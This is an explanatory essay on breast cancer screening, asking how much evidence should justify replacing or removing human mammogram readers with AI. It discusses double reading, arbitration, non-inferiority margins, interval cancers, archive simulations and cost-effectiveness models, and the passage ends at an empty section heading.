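# What evidence should justify removing the human reader from a pipeline of human plus AI

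## How mammograms are read, and the ways a human reader can be removed

Breast cancer screening means taking X-rays, called mammograms, of the breasts of women who have no symptoms, in the hope of finding cancers while they are still easy to treat. In most European programmes, two people read each mammogram. AI software that scores mammograms for signs of cancer can now replace one of them, and some researchers want to let it clear the most normal-looking exams without any human reading them. How much evidence should a programme require before it removes a human reader? Driverless cars, automated benefit decisions and software agents raise versions of the same question, but screening has the advantage that health services count its mistakes, though slowly.

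### One mammogram, two readers

The NHS in England invites women for breast screening every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. After the X-ray, a first reader looks at the images and records an opinion. This reader may be a radiologist or a radiographer with advanced training, and must read at least 5,000 cases a year. A second person then reads the same images, which is called double reading. The NHS's *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) makes double reading mandatory.

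The two readings are often not fully independent. NHS software has a "blind" setting that hides the first opinion from the second reader, but each service chooses whether to use it, and the paperwork may reveal the first opinion anyway. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined five UK services and found only one where the second reader worked blind. Practice is stricter in Norway, where two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends the exam to a consensus meeting (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*).

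If both English readers see nothing wrong, the woman gets a normal result and goes back to the three-year cycle. If they disagree, the exam goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate exams that both readers flagged, to keep recalls down. In the services that Kelly and colleagues studied, 2.7% to 3.9% of exams went to arbitration where it covered only disagreements, compared with 5.6% and 12.1% at the two services that arbitrated every flagged exam. Under either policy, arbitrators see only exams that at least one reader flagged, so they can prevent unnecessary recalls but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

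Recall means asking the woman back to a clinic for more imaging and, if doubt remains, a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for testing. English services recalled 68,664 women in 2023–24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025). The other roughly three-quarters were recalled for something that turned out not to be cancer.

In the United States one radiologist usually reads the mammogram and decides alone. American recall rates are much higher than England's, which is about 3.5%. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports 10.3% for ordinary digital mammography and 8.3% for tomosynthesis, a newer technique that images the breast in slices. England's second reader and arbitrator probably explain some of the gap. Earlier research cited in *Screen-detected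 and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022) found that double reading raises recalls above the single-reader level when no consensus step follows it, and lowers them when one does. But American women also tend to return sooner than the three years between English screenings, so each round has fewer new cancers to find (5.3 to 5.8 per 1,000 exams, against 9 in England). The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of a second reader.

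### Five measures from one table

This example uses 10,000 women and invented numbers close to the English ones. "Cancer" here means a cancer that doctors diagnose either through the screening exam or in the three years before the next exam.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Not recalled | 30 | 9,610 | 9,640 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalled: 90 / 120 = 75%.
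- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it left alone: 9,610 / 9,880 = 97.3%.
- The cancer detection rate is cancers found per 1,000 women screened: 90 in 10,000, or 9 per 1,000.
- The recall rate is 360 / 10,000 = 3.6%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer: 90 / 360 = 25%.

Overall accuracy is not on the list because it is useless here. This programme gives the right answer for 97.0% of women, but a reader who recalled nobody would be right for 98.8% while missing every cancer.

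A programme can calculate the detection rate, recall rate and positive predictive value from just the top row and the number of women screened, so it knows them within weeks or months. To calculate sensitivity, it also needs the 30 in the bottom row, which nobody knows on the day of screening.

Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. American benchmarks follow women for 12 months, and Onega and colleagues report a sensitivity of about 87% over that period. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's mammography AI on old NHS exams. The AI's sensitivity was 91% when they counted only the cancers that the original screening round had found. When they added cancers that surfaced in the following 39 months, including those found at the next screening visit, the AI's sensitivity was 54% and the first human reader's was 44%. The software and the mammograms were the same in both calculations,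 so a sensitivity figure means little without its follow-up period.

### Interval cancers

The 30 women in the bottom row have interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. England has about 3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened, according to the NHS guidance *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024).

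When NHS reviewers go back to the earlier mammogram, they find no visible cancer in about 80% of these cases. In another 13%, the signs were so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7%, most readers would have caught the cancer. So about two of the 30 women in the table had a cancer that a typical reader should have seen.

Interval cancers are the main sign of what screening missed, because a woman with a normal result has no biopsy or other follow-up tests. If she has cancer, the programme finds out when she notices a lump or at her next screen.

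Some cancers found by screening grow so slowly that they would never have done harm. An AI that found more of these would raise the detection rate without helping patients. A fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, is stronger evidence of benefit because most of them are found through symptoms.

Counting interval cancers is slow because the cancers have to grow. England follows women for 36 months after the screen; in a programme that invites women every two years, as Norway's does, the interval is two years. Some American cancer registries also run as much as three years behind, which is why a 2023 paper by Onega and colleagues included exams only up to 2018. A vendor may well have replaced a version of its software before anyone knows how many interval cancers it missed.

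### Why programmes want fewer readers

The usual reason for removing a human reader is a shortage of staff. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) cites workforce figures in which the UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap that could reach 39% by 2029, and about a quarter of its breast radiologists are due to retire within five years. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that many Italian regions cannot yet offer screening to all women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, partly because they lack staff. EDITH, a large British trial, is testing whether one specialist with AI can do work that now takes two.

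Most of the mammograms these scarce readers examine are normal. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that English services screened 2.15 million women in 2024–25 and found 19,291 cancers. At two readings per woman, that is more than 220 readings for every cancer found.

The saving may be smaller than this suggests, because a normal mammogram takes very little time to read. Hovda and colleagues found a median of 25 seconds per reading in Norway. Even allowing a full minute, they estimated that all the screen reading in the country came to 6.5 full-time years of work, or 9% of what radiologists at the breast centres do. Replacing one of the two readers would save half of that. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would more than cancel the gain, since each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. The Norwegian centres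 also treat women who come in with symptoms, so a service that does little except screening would save a larger share of its radiologists' time. Still, although there is much evidence that AI can halve the reading, there is not much that it would solve the shortage of radiologists.

### Four ways to remove a reader

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies and uses about eight labels for their workflows. Most of these workflows are variants of four arrangements. Programmes can also show the AI's marks to both usual readers, or have the AI check exams those readers have passed, but neither removes a reader. The last column of the table below counts first and second readings per 10,000 exams, excluding arbitration.

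| Arrangement | Who sees the image | Who makes the final decision | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Two people | The readers, or an arbitrator | 20,000 |
| AI as second reader | One person, and an arbitrator if that person and the AI disagree | The reader, or an arbitrator | 10,000 |
| AI triage | One person for low scores, two for high scores | The reader or readers, or an arbitrator | 11,000, if the top tenth get two readers |
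| AI-cleared exams | Nobody for the cleared exams, one or two people for the rest | The software for cleared exams, people for the rest | 10,000, if the AI clears half and two people read the rest |
| AI alone | Nobody, until a recalled woman reaches the clinic | The software | 0 |

When AI is the second reader, a person still reads every exam. The software flags an exam when its score passes a set threshold, called the operating point. If the person and the software disagree, the exam goes to human arbitration, which happens more often than with two human readers. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) simulated this on 275,900 past exams and found that arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, first and second readings fell by 46%, but total reader time fell by only 32% because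 more exams went to arbitration.

Workflows differ in how much weight they give the AI's opinion. In those tested in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* (2025), the AI's opinion counts only if it matches the first reader's, and otherwise a second person reads the exam as before. At the other extreme, Sossavi and colleagues describe a version with no arbitration, in which a flag from either the person or the AI is enough for a recall, so a woman can be sent for tests even if the only person who read her mammogram judged that she didn't need them.

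Under AI triage, software first scores each exam, and the score determines how many people will read it. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, gave the highest-scoring exams two readers and all the others one. People still read every exam and make the decision, but for most women one reader now decides, with no colleague to disagree. That reader may also know that the software has rated the exam low-risk.

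Expert panels disagree about which of these two is better. The Italian guidelines reported by Il Sole 24 Ore favour triage and advise against replacing the second reader with AI. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest keeping both readers and giving them AI support, and suggest against using a single reader with AI. The Commission's panel rates the evidence for both recommendations as very low certainty. The European Society of Breast Imaging thinks AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers (*ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025).

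With AI-cleared exams, the software classifies any exam scoring below a chosen threshold as normal, and the woman gets her result without anyone reading the images. People read the remaining exams. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the software cleared 20% to 70% of exams, and in some designs it also recalled the women with the highest scores by itself.

The choice of threshold determines how much reading is saved and how many cancers are missed. An early test of the idea, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019), used 2,652 exams, about a quarter of them with cancer. One threshold cut the reading by 47% but excluded 7% of the exams in which radiologists had correctly spotted a cancer. A more cautious one cut the reading by 17% and excluded 1% of those exams. If those shares held for the 10,000 women above, the first threshold would miss about six of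 the 90 cancers and the second about one. AITIC, a Spanish trial, has since tried the arrangement on live screening exams.

Using AI alone removes the human reader altogether. Researchers have mostly used it as a benchmark, but it may save money. In Hill and Roadevin's model of English screening, replacing one reader saves £31 over the lifetime of each woman invited, and replacing both saves £160. The estimated health gain from AI alone is tiny, and its margin of error easily includes a loss. The model's accuracy figures come from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists also read every exam, so no woman in it depended on the software alone.

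### Seen and unseen images

AI as second reader and AI-cleared exams can both require 10,000 human readings. The most important difference, which the last column of the table doesn't show, is how those readings are distributed. When AI is the second reader, a human reads every woman's exam once, whereas with AI-cleared exams, humans read half the women's exams twice and the rest not at all.

Suppose the AI gives a low score to a mammogram with a visible cancer. If the AI is the second reader, the first reader can still flag the exam, and an arbitrator will review it. If the AI is used for triage, one human reads the exam instead of two. If the AI clears the exam without a human reader, the woman receives a normal result, and the error stays hidden until she has symptoms or comes back for her next screen.

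The programme also loses an early warning that something has changed. While a person reads every exam, the programme can compare the human readings with the software's and notice a sudden jump in disagreements. For exams the software clears without a human reader, the programme can do this only if it has people read a sample. Otherwise it has to wait for interval cancers to appear.

A trial of one reader plus AI therefore measures how well the two perform together. They may do as well as two people partly because the person catches what the software misses, so the result doesn't show how well the software would perform on exams it handles by itself. The two arrangements that leave images unseen by a person need evidence about cancers in the exams the AI calls normal. Those cancers are rare and take a long time to be discovered. The central question is what that evidence should be, and how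 much more is needed than when a person still looks at every image.

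## What a second check adds, and how much data it takes to show it can go

A second reader finds additional cancers only on exams where the first reader has missed one. Choosing between AI and a human second reader by how many cancers each finds alone can therefore make screening worse, because the one that finds more overall may find fewer of those the first reader missed.

### A more accurate reader can make a worse pair

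Suppose the women in a programme have 800 cancers between them, and each human reader, working alone, finds 75%. The first reader finds 600 and misses 200. The second also finds 600, including 100 of the 200 that the first missed, so together they find 700.

An AI that replaces the second reader might find 80% of the cancers alone. That is 640, or 40 more than either person finds. But if it misses 70% of the cancers the first reader missed, it adds only 60, and the pair finds 660, which is 40 fewer than the two people found together.

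| Second reader | Cancers found alone | Found among the first reader's 200 misses | Found by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| AI that finds 80% | 640 | 60 | 660 |
| AI that finds 70% but makes different mistakes | 560 | 120 | 720 |

In general, if the first reader finds a share *s* of the cancers and the second catches a share *r* of the rest, the pair finds *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*. The share *r* would equal the share of all cancers the second reader would find alone only if the two readers' errors were independent. In that case, the second person here would catch 75% of the first one's misses, and the pair would find 750 cancers. Real errors are correlated because some cancers are hard for anybody to see, so each reader is more likely than average to miss a cancer that the other missed.

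Replacing one of two radiologists with AI can slightly raise or lower the number of cancers found. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists found 105 of the 115 cancers that they or the AI detected. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have caught the other ten but missed four or five of the 105, though a difference that small could easily be chance. A Norwegian simulation, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, found slightly fewer cancers with AI and one radiologist (5.9 per 1,000 exams) than with two radiologists (6.1).

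The worked example also assumes that arbitration keeps every correct flag, but Norwegian data in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* suggest that it doesn't. Consensus meetings led to the diagnosis of 697 cancers that only one radiologist had flagged. They also dismissed 97 exams flagged by one radiologist, and 20 flagged by both, in women who went on to have interval cancers. Some of those flags may have pointed at something harmless while the cancer grew elsewhere, so the meetings dismissed at most about one in eight useful lone flags.

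Arbitrators may be even more likely to dismiss a finding when it comes from a machine. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, the report of the ScreenTrustCAD trial, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) suspect that radiologists discounted flags from the AI alone because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. If arbitrators dismissed a quarter of the AI's 60 extra cancers in the example, the pair would find 645.

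### What the second human reader contributes

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used a year of routine data from England on 805,206 women, in whom the programme found 7,055 cancers. Only the second reader had flagged 627 of them, or 8.9%. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 exams in the Netherlands. The second reader added 82 cancers to the first reader's 616, and those 82 were 11.7% of the total. In Norway, only one radiologist had flagged 23% of the cancers found at screening, so the second reader's share would be 11.5% if those split evenly between the two readers.

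These shares leave out the cancers that both readers missed. Coolen and colleagues also traced 162 interval cancers, which makes it possible to estimate *r*. The first reader missed 250 cancers, and the second caught 82 of them, or a third. A Dutch study from the era of X-ray film, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm and colleagues, 2009), found that a second radiologist raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%, so the second caught only 13% of the cancers the first had missed. Many of these misses are unavoidable, since most interval cancers don't show on the earlier mammogram.

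So the worked example favoured the second person. With *r* at a third, the two people find about 666 cancers, and the AI pair's 660 looks like a reasonable trade. To tell which of these situations it is in, a programme has to measure how many of its own first readers' misses each candidate catches, because the AI's accuracy alone doesn't show this.

The value of finding the extra cancers is less clear. In the English data, 30.5% of those found only by the second reader were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and may never do harm, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The invasive ones were smaller, at 14.2 mm on average against 16.7 mm, and tended to be of lower grade. The second reader may be catching dangerous cancers early or catching harmless ones. The best evidence of benefit comes from the European Commission's 2019 review, which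 pooled three cohort studies and found 22% fewer interval cancers with double reading than with single reading (95% confidence interval 5% to 36%). But those studies date from 1996 to 2009, before digital mammography took over. Ten of the Commission's experts judged the benefit small and nine judged it moderate.

In the English data, arbitration also more than offset the second reader's extra recalls. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of women. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised that to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. Compared with the first reader's decisions, the full process found 627 more cancers and recalled about 5,400 fewer women. The Dutch programme had no arbitration and recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. There, the second reader's 82 cancers came with 530 false alarms.

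Arbitration works less well if the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 1.1 million English women in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if they couldn't, so seeing it let more doubtful recalls skip arbitration. When the first reader had flagged nothing, the second flagged about 2.3% of exams either way, so seeing a "normal" opinion didn't seem to stop second readers from catching misses. Software that scores the image without access to the first reader's opinion avoids this influence.

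All these studies estimate how well one reader would perform alone by using data from readers who knew that somebody else would check the same exam. Those readers might read differently without a second check, a weakness that Coolen and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much worse is "no worse"?

Because a trial can't prove that two methods are exactly equal, researchers decide in advance how large a loss they will accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and test whether they can rule out a larger one. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and the new method passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

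ScreenTrustCAD used a relative margin of 15%. In a programme that finds 600 cancers per 100,000 women, this allows a new method to find up to 90 fewer. A method can even pass when the trial shows that it is worse. This would happen if a new arrangement detected 92% as many cancers as the old one, with an interval from 88% to 96%. The whole interval is below 100%, which shows a real loss, but above the 85% limit, so the arrangement would still qualify as "non-inferior".

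A 15% margin is larger than the second reader's whole contribution to cancer detection. The first reader alone found 91% of the cancers that the full process found in the English data, and 88% in the Dutch data (the lower end of the confidence interval is about 86%). A programme that dropped its second reader without a replacement would therefore still fall within the margin for cancer detection. Dembrower and colleagues chose the margin because an earlier study had found that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. But programmes use two readers partly to protect women from that kind of variation, so it is a strange basis for deciding how large a loss of detection to accept.

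Drug regulators apply stricter principles: a new drug should keep at least half of the old drug's known effect, and the loss should be clinically acceptable, with the narrower of the two margins applying (*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*). If single reading is treated as the placebo, keeping half of the second reader's effect means a margin of about 4.5% to 6%, or 27 to 35 cancers per 100,000 women. A margin that narrow requires a much larger trial. ScreenTrustCAD was planned for 55,000 women, and a rough calculation from the same planning assumptions gives about 360,000 for a 5% margin.

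The body responsible for the screening programme should set the non-inferiority margin, with women who attend screening taking part, and should publish it before the trial starts. In ScreenTrustCAD, a meeting of radiologists and statisticians that included three of the trial's authors chose the margin. European drug regulators have discussed surveying experts, according to *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*. Experts can calculate how much of the second reader's effect a margin preserves, but radiologists and statisticians have no special authority to decide how many missed cancers the saved reading time is worth. Investigators also have a reason to prefer a wide margin, since it makes a trial smaller and easier to pass.

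Running a non-inferiority trial carelessly also makes it easier to pass, because treating the two arms more alike makes their results look more alike. If 10% of participants cross over to the other arm, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. The same could happen in a screening trial if readers unofficially rechecked some women's scans in the AI arm.

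Small losses can also build up from one trial to the next, which trial statisticians call biocreep. A slightly inferior treatment passes and becomes the standard against which the next one is compared (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*). A screening programme might replace its second reader, later move to triage, and then let the software clear low-risk exams. If each of these three steps lost the full 15%, detection would fall from 600 cancers per 100,000 women to 368.

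That is a worst case, because an arrangement that really loses 15% has only a 2.5% chance of passing each trial. Losses of 5% are more worrying because they would almost always pass a trial as precise as ScreenTrustCAD turned out to be. Three such losses in a row would mean 86 fewer cancers detected per 100,000 women, even though each arrangement had passed its trial.

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled evidence. The screening equivalent would be to compare every new arrangement with two human readers, even if the programme stopped using them several steps ago, and to set one limit on the extra cancers missed across all the steps. This only works if two people still read some of the programme's exams.

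### No missed cancers in 6,000 exams

When software clears exams by itself, missed cancers may be so rare that a large sample contains none. Suppose a programme verifies 6,000 exams that the AI called normal and finds no missed cancer. If the true rate of missed cancer is *p* per exam, the chance of finding none in *n* exams is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", if there are no events in *n* cases, the rate is probably below 3/*n*. For 6,000 exams, that limit is 0.5 per 1,000.

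A rate of 0.5 per 1,000 is not negligible. If the AI cleared half of England's 2.15 million exams a year, it would miss almost 540 cancers at that rate, compared with about 19,300 that the programme finds. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per 1,000 takes 30,000 verified exams without a miss. If the 6,000 exams included one missed cancer, the upper limit would rise to about 0.8 per 1,000.

The programme also has to decide what counts as a miss. Even a perfectly cleared group would probably produce some interval cancers over three years, so it is fairer to count only the cancers that two human readers would have found. This requires two people to read the whole sample and the programme to follow up whatever they flag. The rule of three also assumes a random sample of the exams that the AI will go on to clear, so six thousand exams from one hospital, with one make of X-ray machine, are much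 weaker evidence for another hospital.

### A model in which AI alone is the best buy

The 2026 economic model by Hill and Roadevin favours removing both human readers, although it takes a lot of data to rule out even modest harm. The model simulates 100,000 women from their first NHS invitation at 50 until death. About 9% develop breast cancer, and each cancer has a date when a mammogram could first show it and a later date when it would cause symptoms. The accuracy of the reading method determines whether screening finds the cancer between those dates. Earlier detection usually means an earlier stage, cheaper treatment and better survival. Hill and Roadevin ran the simulation 2,000 times, varying the inputs within their plausible ranges.

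Most of the model's inputs came from British data, but the effect of AI on accuracy came only from ScreenTrustCAD, a study of one AI product at one Stockholm hospital. The model measures health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

| Reading method | Change in cost per woman invited | Change in QALYs per woman | Cancers found by screening, per 100,000 | Breast cancer deaths, per 100,000 |
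|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | – | – | 4,621 | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | −£31 | +0.00019 | 4,840 | 1,506 |
| Two people and AI | +£73 | +0.00023 | 4,860 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | −£160 | +0.00009 | 4,698 | 1,535 |

With a QALY valued at £20,000, AI alone had a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective choice. That certainty comes from its saving of £160 per woman. The health gain is 0.00009 QALYs, or about 47 minutes of full health per woman, with a 95% interval from a loss of nearly seven hours to a gain of just over eight. At that value per QALY, the central estimate is worth £1.80 and the worst end of the interval is a loss of £15, both small next to the saving. Each woman would have to lose almost three days of full health under AI alone before two human readers became more cost-effective. On the model's central estimates, going from one person and AI to AI alone saves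 another £128 per woman and leads to 29 more breast cancer deaths per 100,000.

Nearly everything therefore depends on the cost of a human reading. Hill and Roadevin put it at £25.11, compared with £5.91 for the AI with its running costs included. At the radiologist salary they use, £25.11 pays for roughly 20 minutes of work, but the median reading in Norway takes 25 seconds. Other estimates are far lower. Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo (2023) used £5.90 for an NHS radiologist in *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology*. Coolen and colleagues report that Dutch radiologists accounted for less than 10% of the €66 total cost per screen, or under €6.60 for two readings.

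If a human reading costs £5.90, replacing one person with an AI that costs £5.91 saves nothing. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues found a similar result, with one person plus AI having a 54% chance of being better value, against 46% for two people. For AI alone, the saving on each screen would fall from about £44 to £6, and the £160 would shrink to perhaps £20 or £30. AI alone might still be better value, but the possible £15 health loss would no longer be negligible. Hill and Roadevin describe a one-way sensitivity test that doubled the price of the AI, but the price of the person matters much more.

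The label "AI alone" is also misleading, because in ScreenTrustCAD two radiologists discussed every exam the AI flagged and decided whether to recall the woman. The AI flagged 3,162 exams, and the radiologists recalled 861 of those women. Ordinary double reading led to 1,629 recalls. If every woman the AI flagged had been recalled, recalls would have nearly doubled instead of falling by about half. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In its model, AI alone produced the largest health gain, but it also produced many more false alarms and cost more than double reading. Using AI to assist human readers was better value in the model.

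Even the direction of the health gain is uncertain. In the Swedish trial, AI alone led to slightly fewer cancer diagnoses than two radiologists (246 against 250), but in the model it finds slightly more. This difference might arise because the model applies the trial's results separately to each age and breast-density group.

The model also assumes that AI and people find cancers at the same mix of stages, and ScreenTrustCAD's design doesn't allow a comparison of interval cancers between reading methods. Wild, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, tested how much this matters when AI replaces one reader. A more sensitive AI was worth a higher price if each extra cancer found at screening meant one fewer interval cancer. If interval cancers stayed the same, greater sensitivity lowered the price worth paying, and at high sensitivity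 the AI became uneconomic.

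## Tests on archived mammograms

Researchers can test AI on old mammograms without waiting three years for interval cancers to appear, because a screening archive already records which women later had cancer. It also holds the images and each reader's decision. Researchers run the software on the images, choose a threshold, and recalculate the programme's results without some of the human readings. To simulate AI as second reader, they replace the second person's decision with the software's output. To simulate AI-cleared exams, they relabel every exam below the threshold as normal and count the cancers among them. These tests put no woman at risk, and researchers can try many thresholds on the same exams.

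The first simulations were small. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, used a cancer-rich sample from earlier reader experiments. Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, used 9,581 ordinary Swedish screening exams and found no screen-detected cancers in the 1,829 with the lowest scores. By the rule of three, the true rate in that group could still be as high as 1.6 per 1,000. The lower-scoring half of all the exams contained 7 of the 68 cancers, 6 of them clearly visible.

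### A million Norwegian exams

Measuring such small rates takes far more exams. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran the commercial product Vara on 1,017,208 exams from ten Norwegian centres between 2004 and 2021. Two radiologists had read each exam. Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 had appeared as interval cancers within two years.

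The table shows how many of these cancers were in the exams with the lowest AI scores. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the number of human readings saved per screen-detected cancer lost, counting only what each row adds to the row above.

| Exams cleared | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them | Readings saved per extra cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
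| Lowest 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) | 48,000 |
| Lowest 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) | 4,700 |
| Lowest 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) | 2,200 |
| Lowest 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) | 900 |

If the programme had cleared exams unread at the 70% threshold, it would have missed 107 cancers that its readers had found, or 0.15 for every 1,000 exams cleared (margin of error roughly 0.12 to 0.18). If the same shares held in England, clearing 70% of exams would miss about 345 of the 19,291 cancers found in 2024–25, while clearing 50% would miss about 68.

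The number of cancers lost per exam cleared rises steeply with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% saves about 900 readings for each extra cancer lost, or a little over six hours of a radiologist's time at the Norwegian median of 25 seconds per reading. The average over the whole 90% is much higher, at about 30 hours per cancer lost, because clearing the first half of the exams loses so few cancers. Both figures leave out the time saved on consensus meetings and recalls. A programme choosing a threshold should consider the time saved per cancer lost among the last exams it clears, as well as the average.

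Two radiologists had already missed the 625 interval cancers in the lowest 70%, so these are not an additional loss, but they do affect how far a "normal" result from the software could be trusted. About one in every 1,000 women cleared by the software would either be diagnosed with cancer before her next screen or have a cancer that the two radiologists would have found. Only one in seven of those women would have been better off with human readers.

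If the AI scores were unrelated to interval cancers, about 70% of those cancers would have fallen in the lowest-scoring 70% of exams. Only 34.5% did, so the software detects something in exams that both radiologists passed. Hovda and colleagues estimate that clearing the lowest 70% would reduce the programme's sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%, assuming the radiologists found nothing extra in the exams they still read.

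Some of the 107 lost cancers were borderline. For 40 of them, one radiologist had given the lowest score, 1, and the other a 2, so a different pair might easily have missed them. But both radiologists had independently scored 12 others at 3 or higher, meaning at least intermediate suspicion, and most readers would probably have caught these.

Twelve such errors among 712,000 cleared exams is about one in 59,000. A study would need about 178,000 verified cleared exams to have a 95% chance of including at least one such error. A trial with tens of thousands of women could therefore easily include none, and a very large archive is the only practical place to look for them before clearing begins.

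### Replacing the second reader on paper

Kelly and colleagues' study of Google's AI used exams from 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. The AI had higher sensitivity over 39 months than the first human reader (54% against 44%) but slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). It flagged about 208 more cancers than the first reader and wrongly flagged about 1,000 more women.

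Kelly and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. This is very loose for specificity, because the first reader wrongly flagged 4.8% of women without cancer, so the AI could have almost doubled the false alarms and still passed. The margin isn't strict for sensitivity either. In the Norwegian data, clearing 80% of exams would lose 200 cancers but lower sensitivity by only about 2.6 points.

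The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. First and second readings by people fell from 249,916 to 133,943, a total that includes two human readings for each exam the software couldn't process. Arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408, and each takes about as much reader time as five ordinary readings.

One reader plus AI flagged 231 cancers that the two original readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had flagged. Most of the 40 missed cancers were not harmless, since 35 were invasive or high-grade, as were 215 of the 231 additional cancers found. Overall, detection rose by 18% to 20%, depending on the service's arbitration policy.

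But "detection" here means only that the person or the AI flagged the exam. The simulation stopped before arbitration, and the archive doesn't show how arbitrators would have judged the 231 extra cancers, because neither original reader had flagged them.

### What arbitrators did with the extra flags

In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers worked in pairs on 8,732 exams that needed arbitration. The exams came from 45,602 women at two of the same services.

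| Sensitivity over 39 months | Two people | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| After arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the person and AI together had flagged about 70 more cancers than the two people. After arbitration, they were ahead by only about nine, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The biggest losses were among cancers that the original programme had missed. The person and AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers before arbitration, but only 8.8% after it.

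The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so its marks gave little reason to recall the woman. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. The arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical, since 93% of the exams they arbitrated were from women without cancer. They could also compare the exams with earlier mammograms, which the AI could not do.

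Warren and colleagues still found that replacing the second reader was non-inferior, and they estimated that it would cut reading time by 40%. The evidence therefore supports replacement as a way to save work, but gives little support to the hope of finding almost a fifth more cancers, at least with this software and these arbitrators.

Simulations of AI-cleared exams also assume that readers' behaviour would not change. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but note that it may not hold, because people find abnormalities more easily when they are more common. If the Norwegian programme had cleared 70% of its exams, screen-detected cancers would have been more than three times as common in the rest, at 19 per 1,000 instead of 6. Readers could make up for the 107 lost cancers by finding 9% of the 1,187 interval cancers in the remaining exams. They might also do worse, for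 example by trusting a low score within that group.

However, readers can't find a cancer in an exam they never see, no matter how their behaviour changes. The estimate of 107 lost cancers therefore depends less on guesses about readers' behaviour than the estimate of 231 gained cancers does. This makes archived exams better evidence of how many cancers would be missed if AI cleared exams without a human reader than of how many more would be found with AI as a second reader.

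### The earlier promise of computer-aided detection

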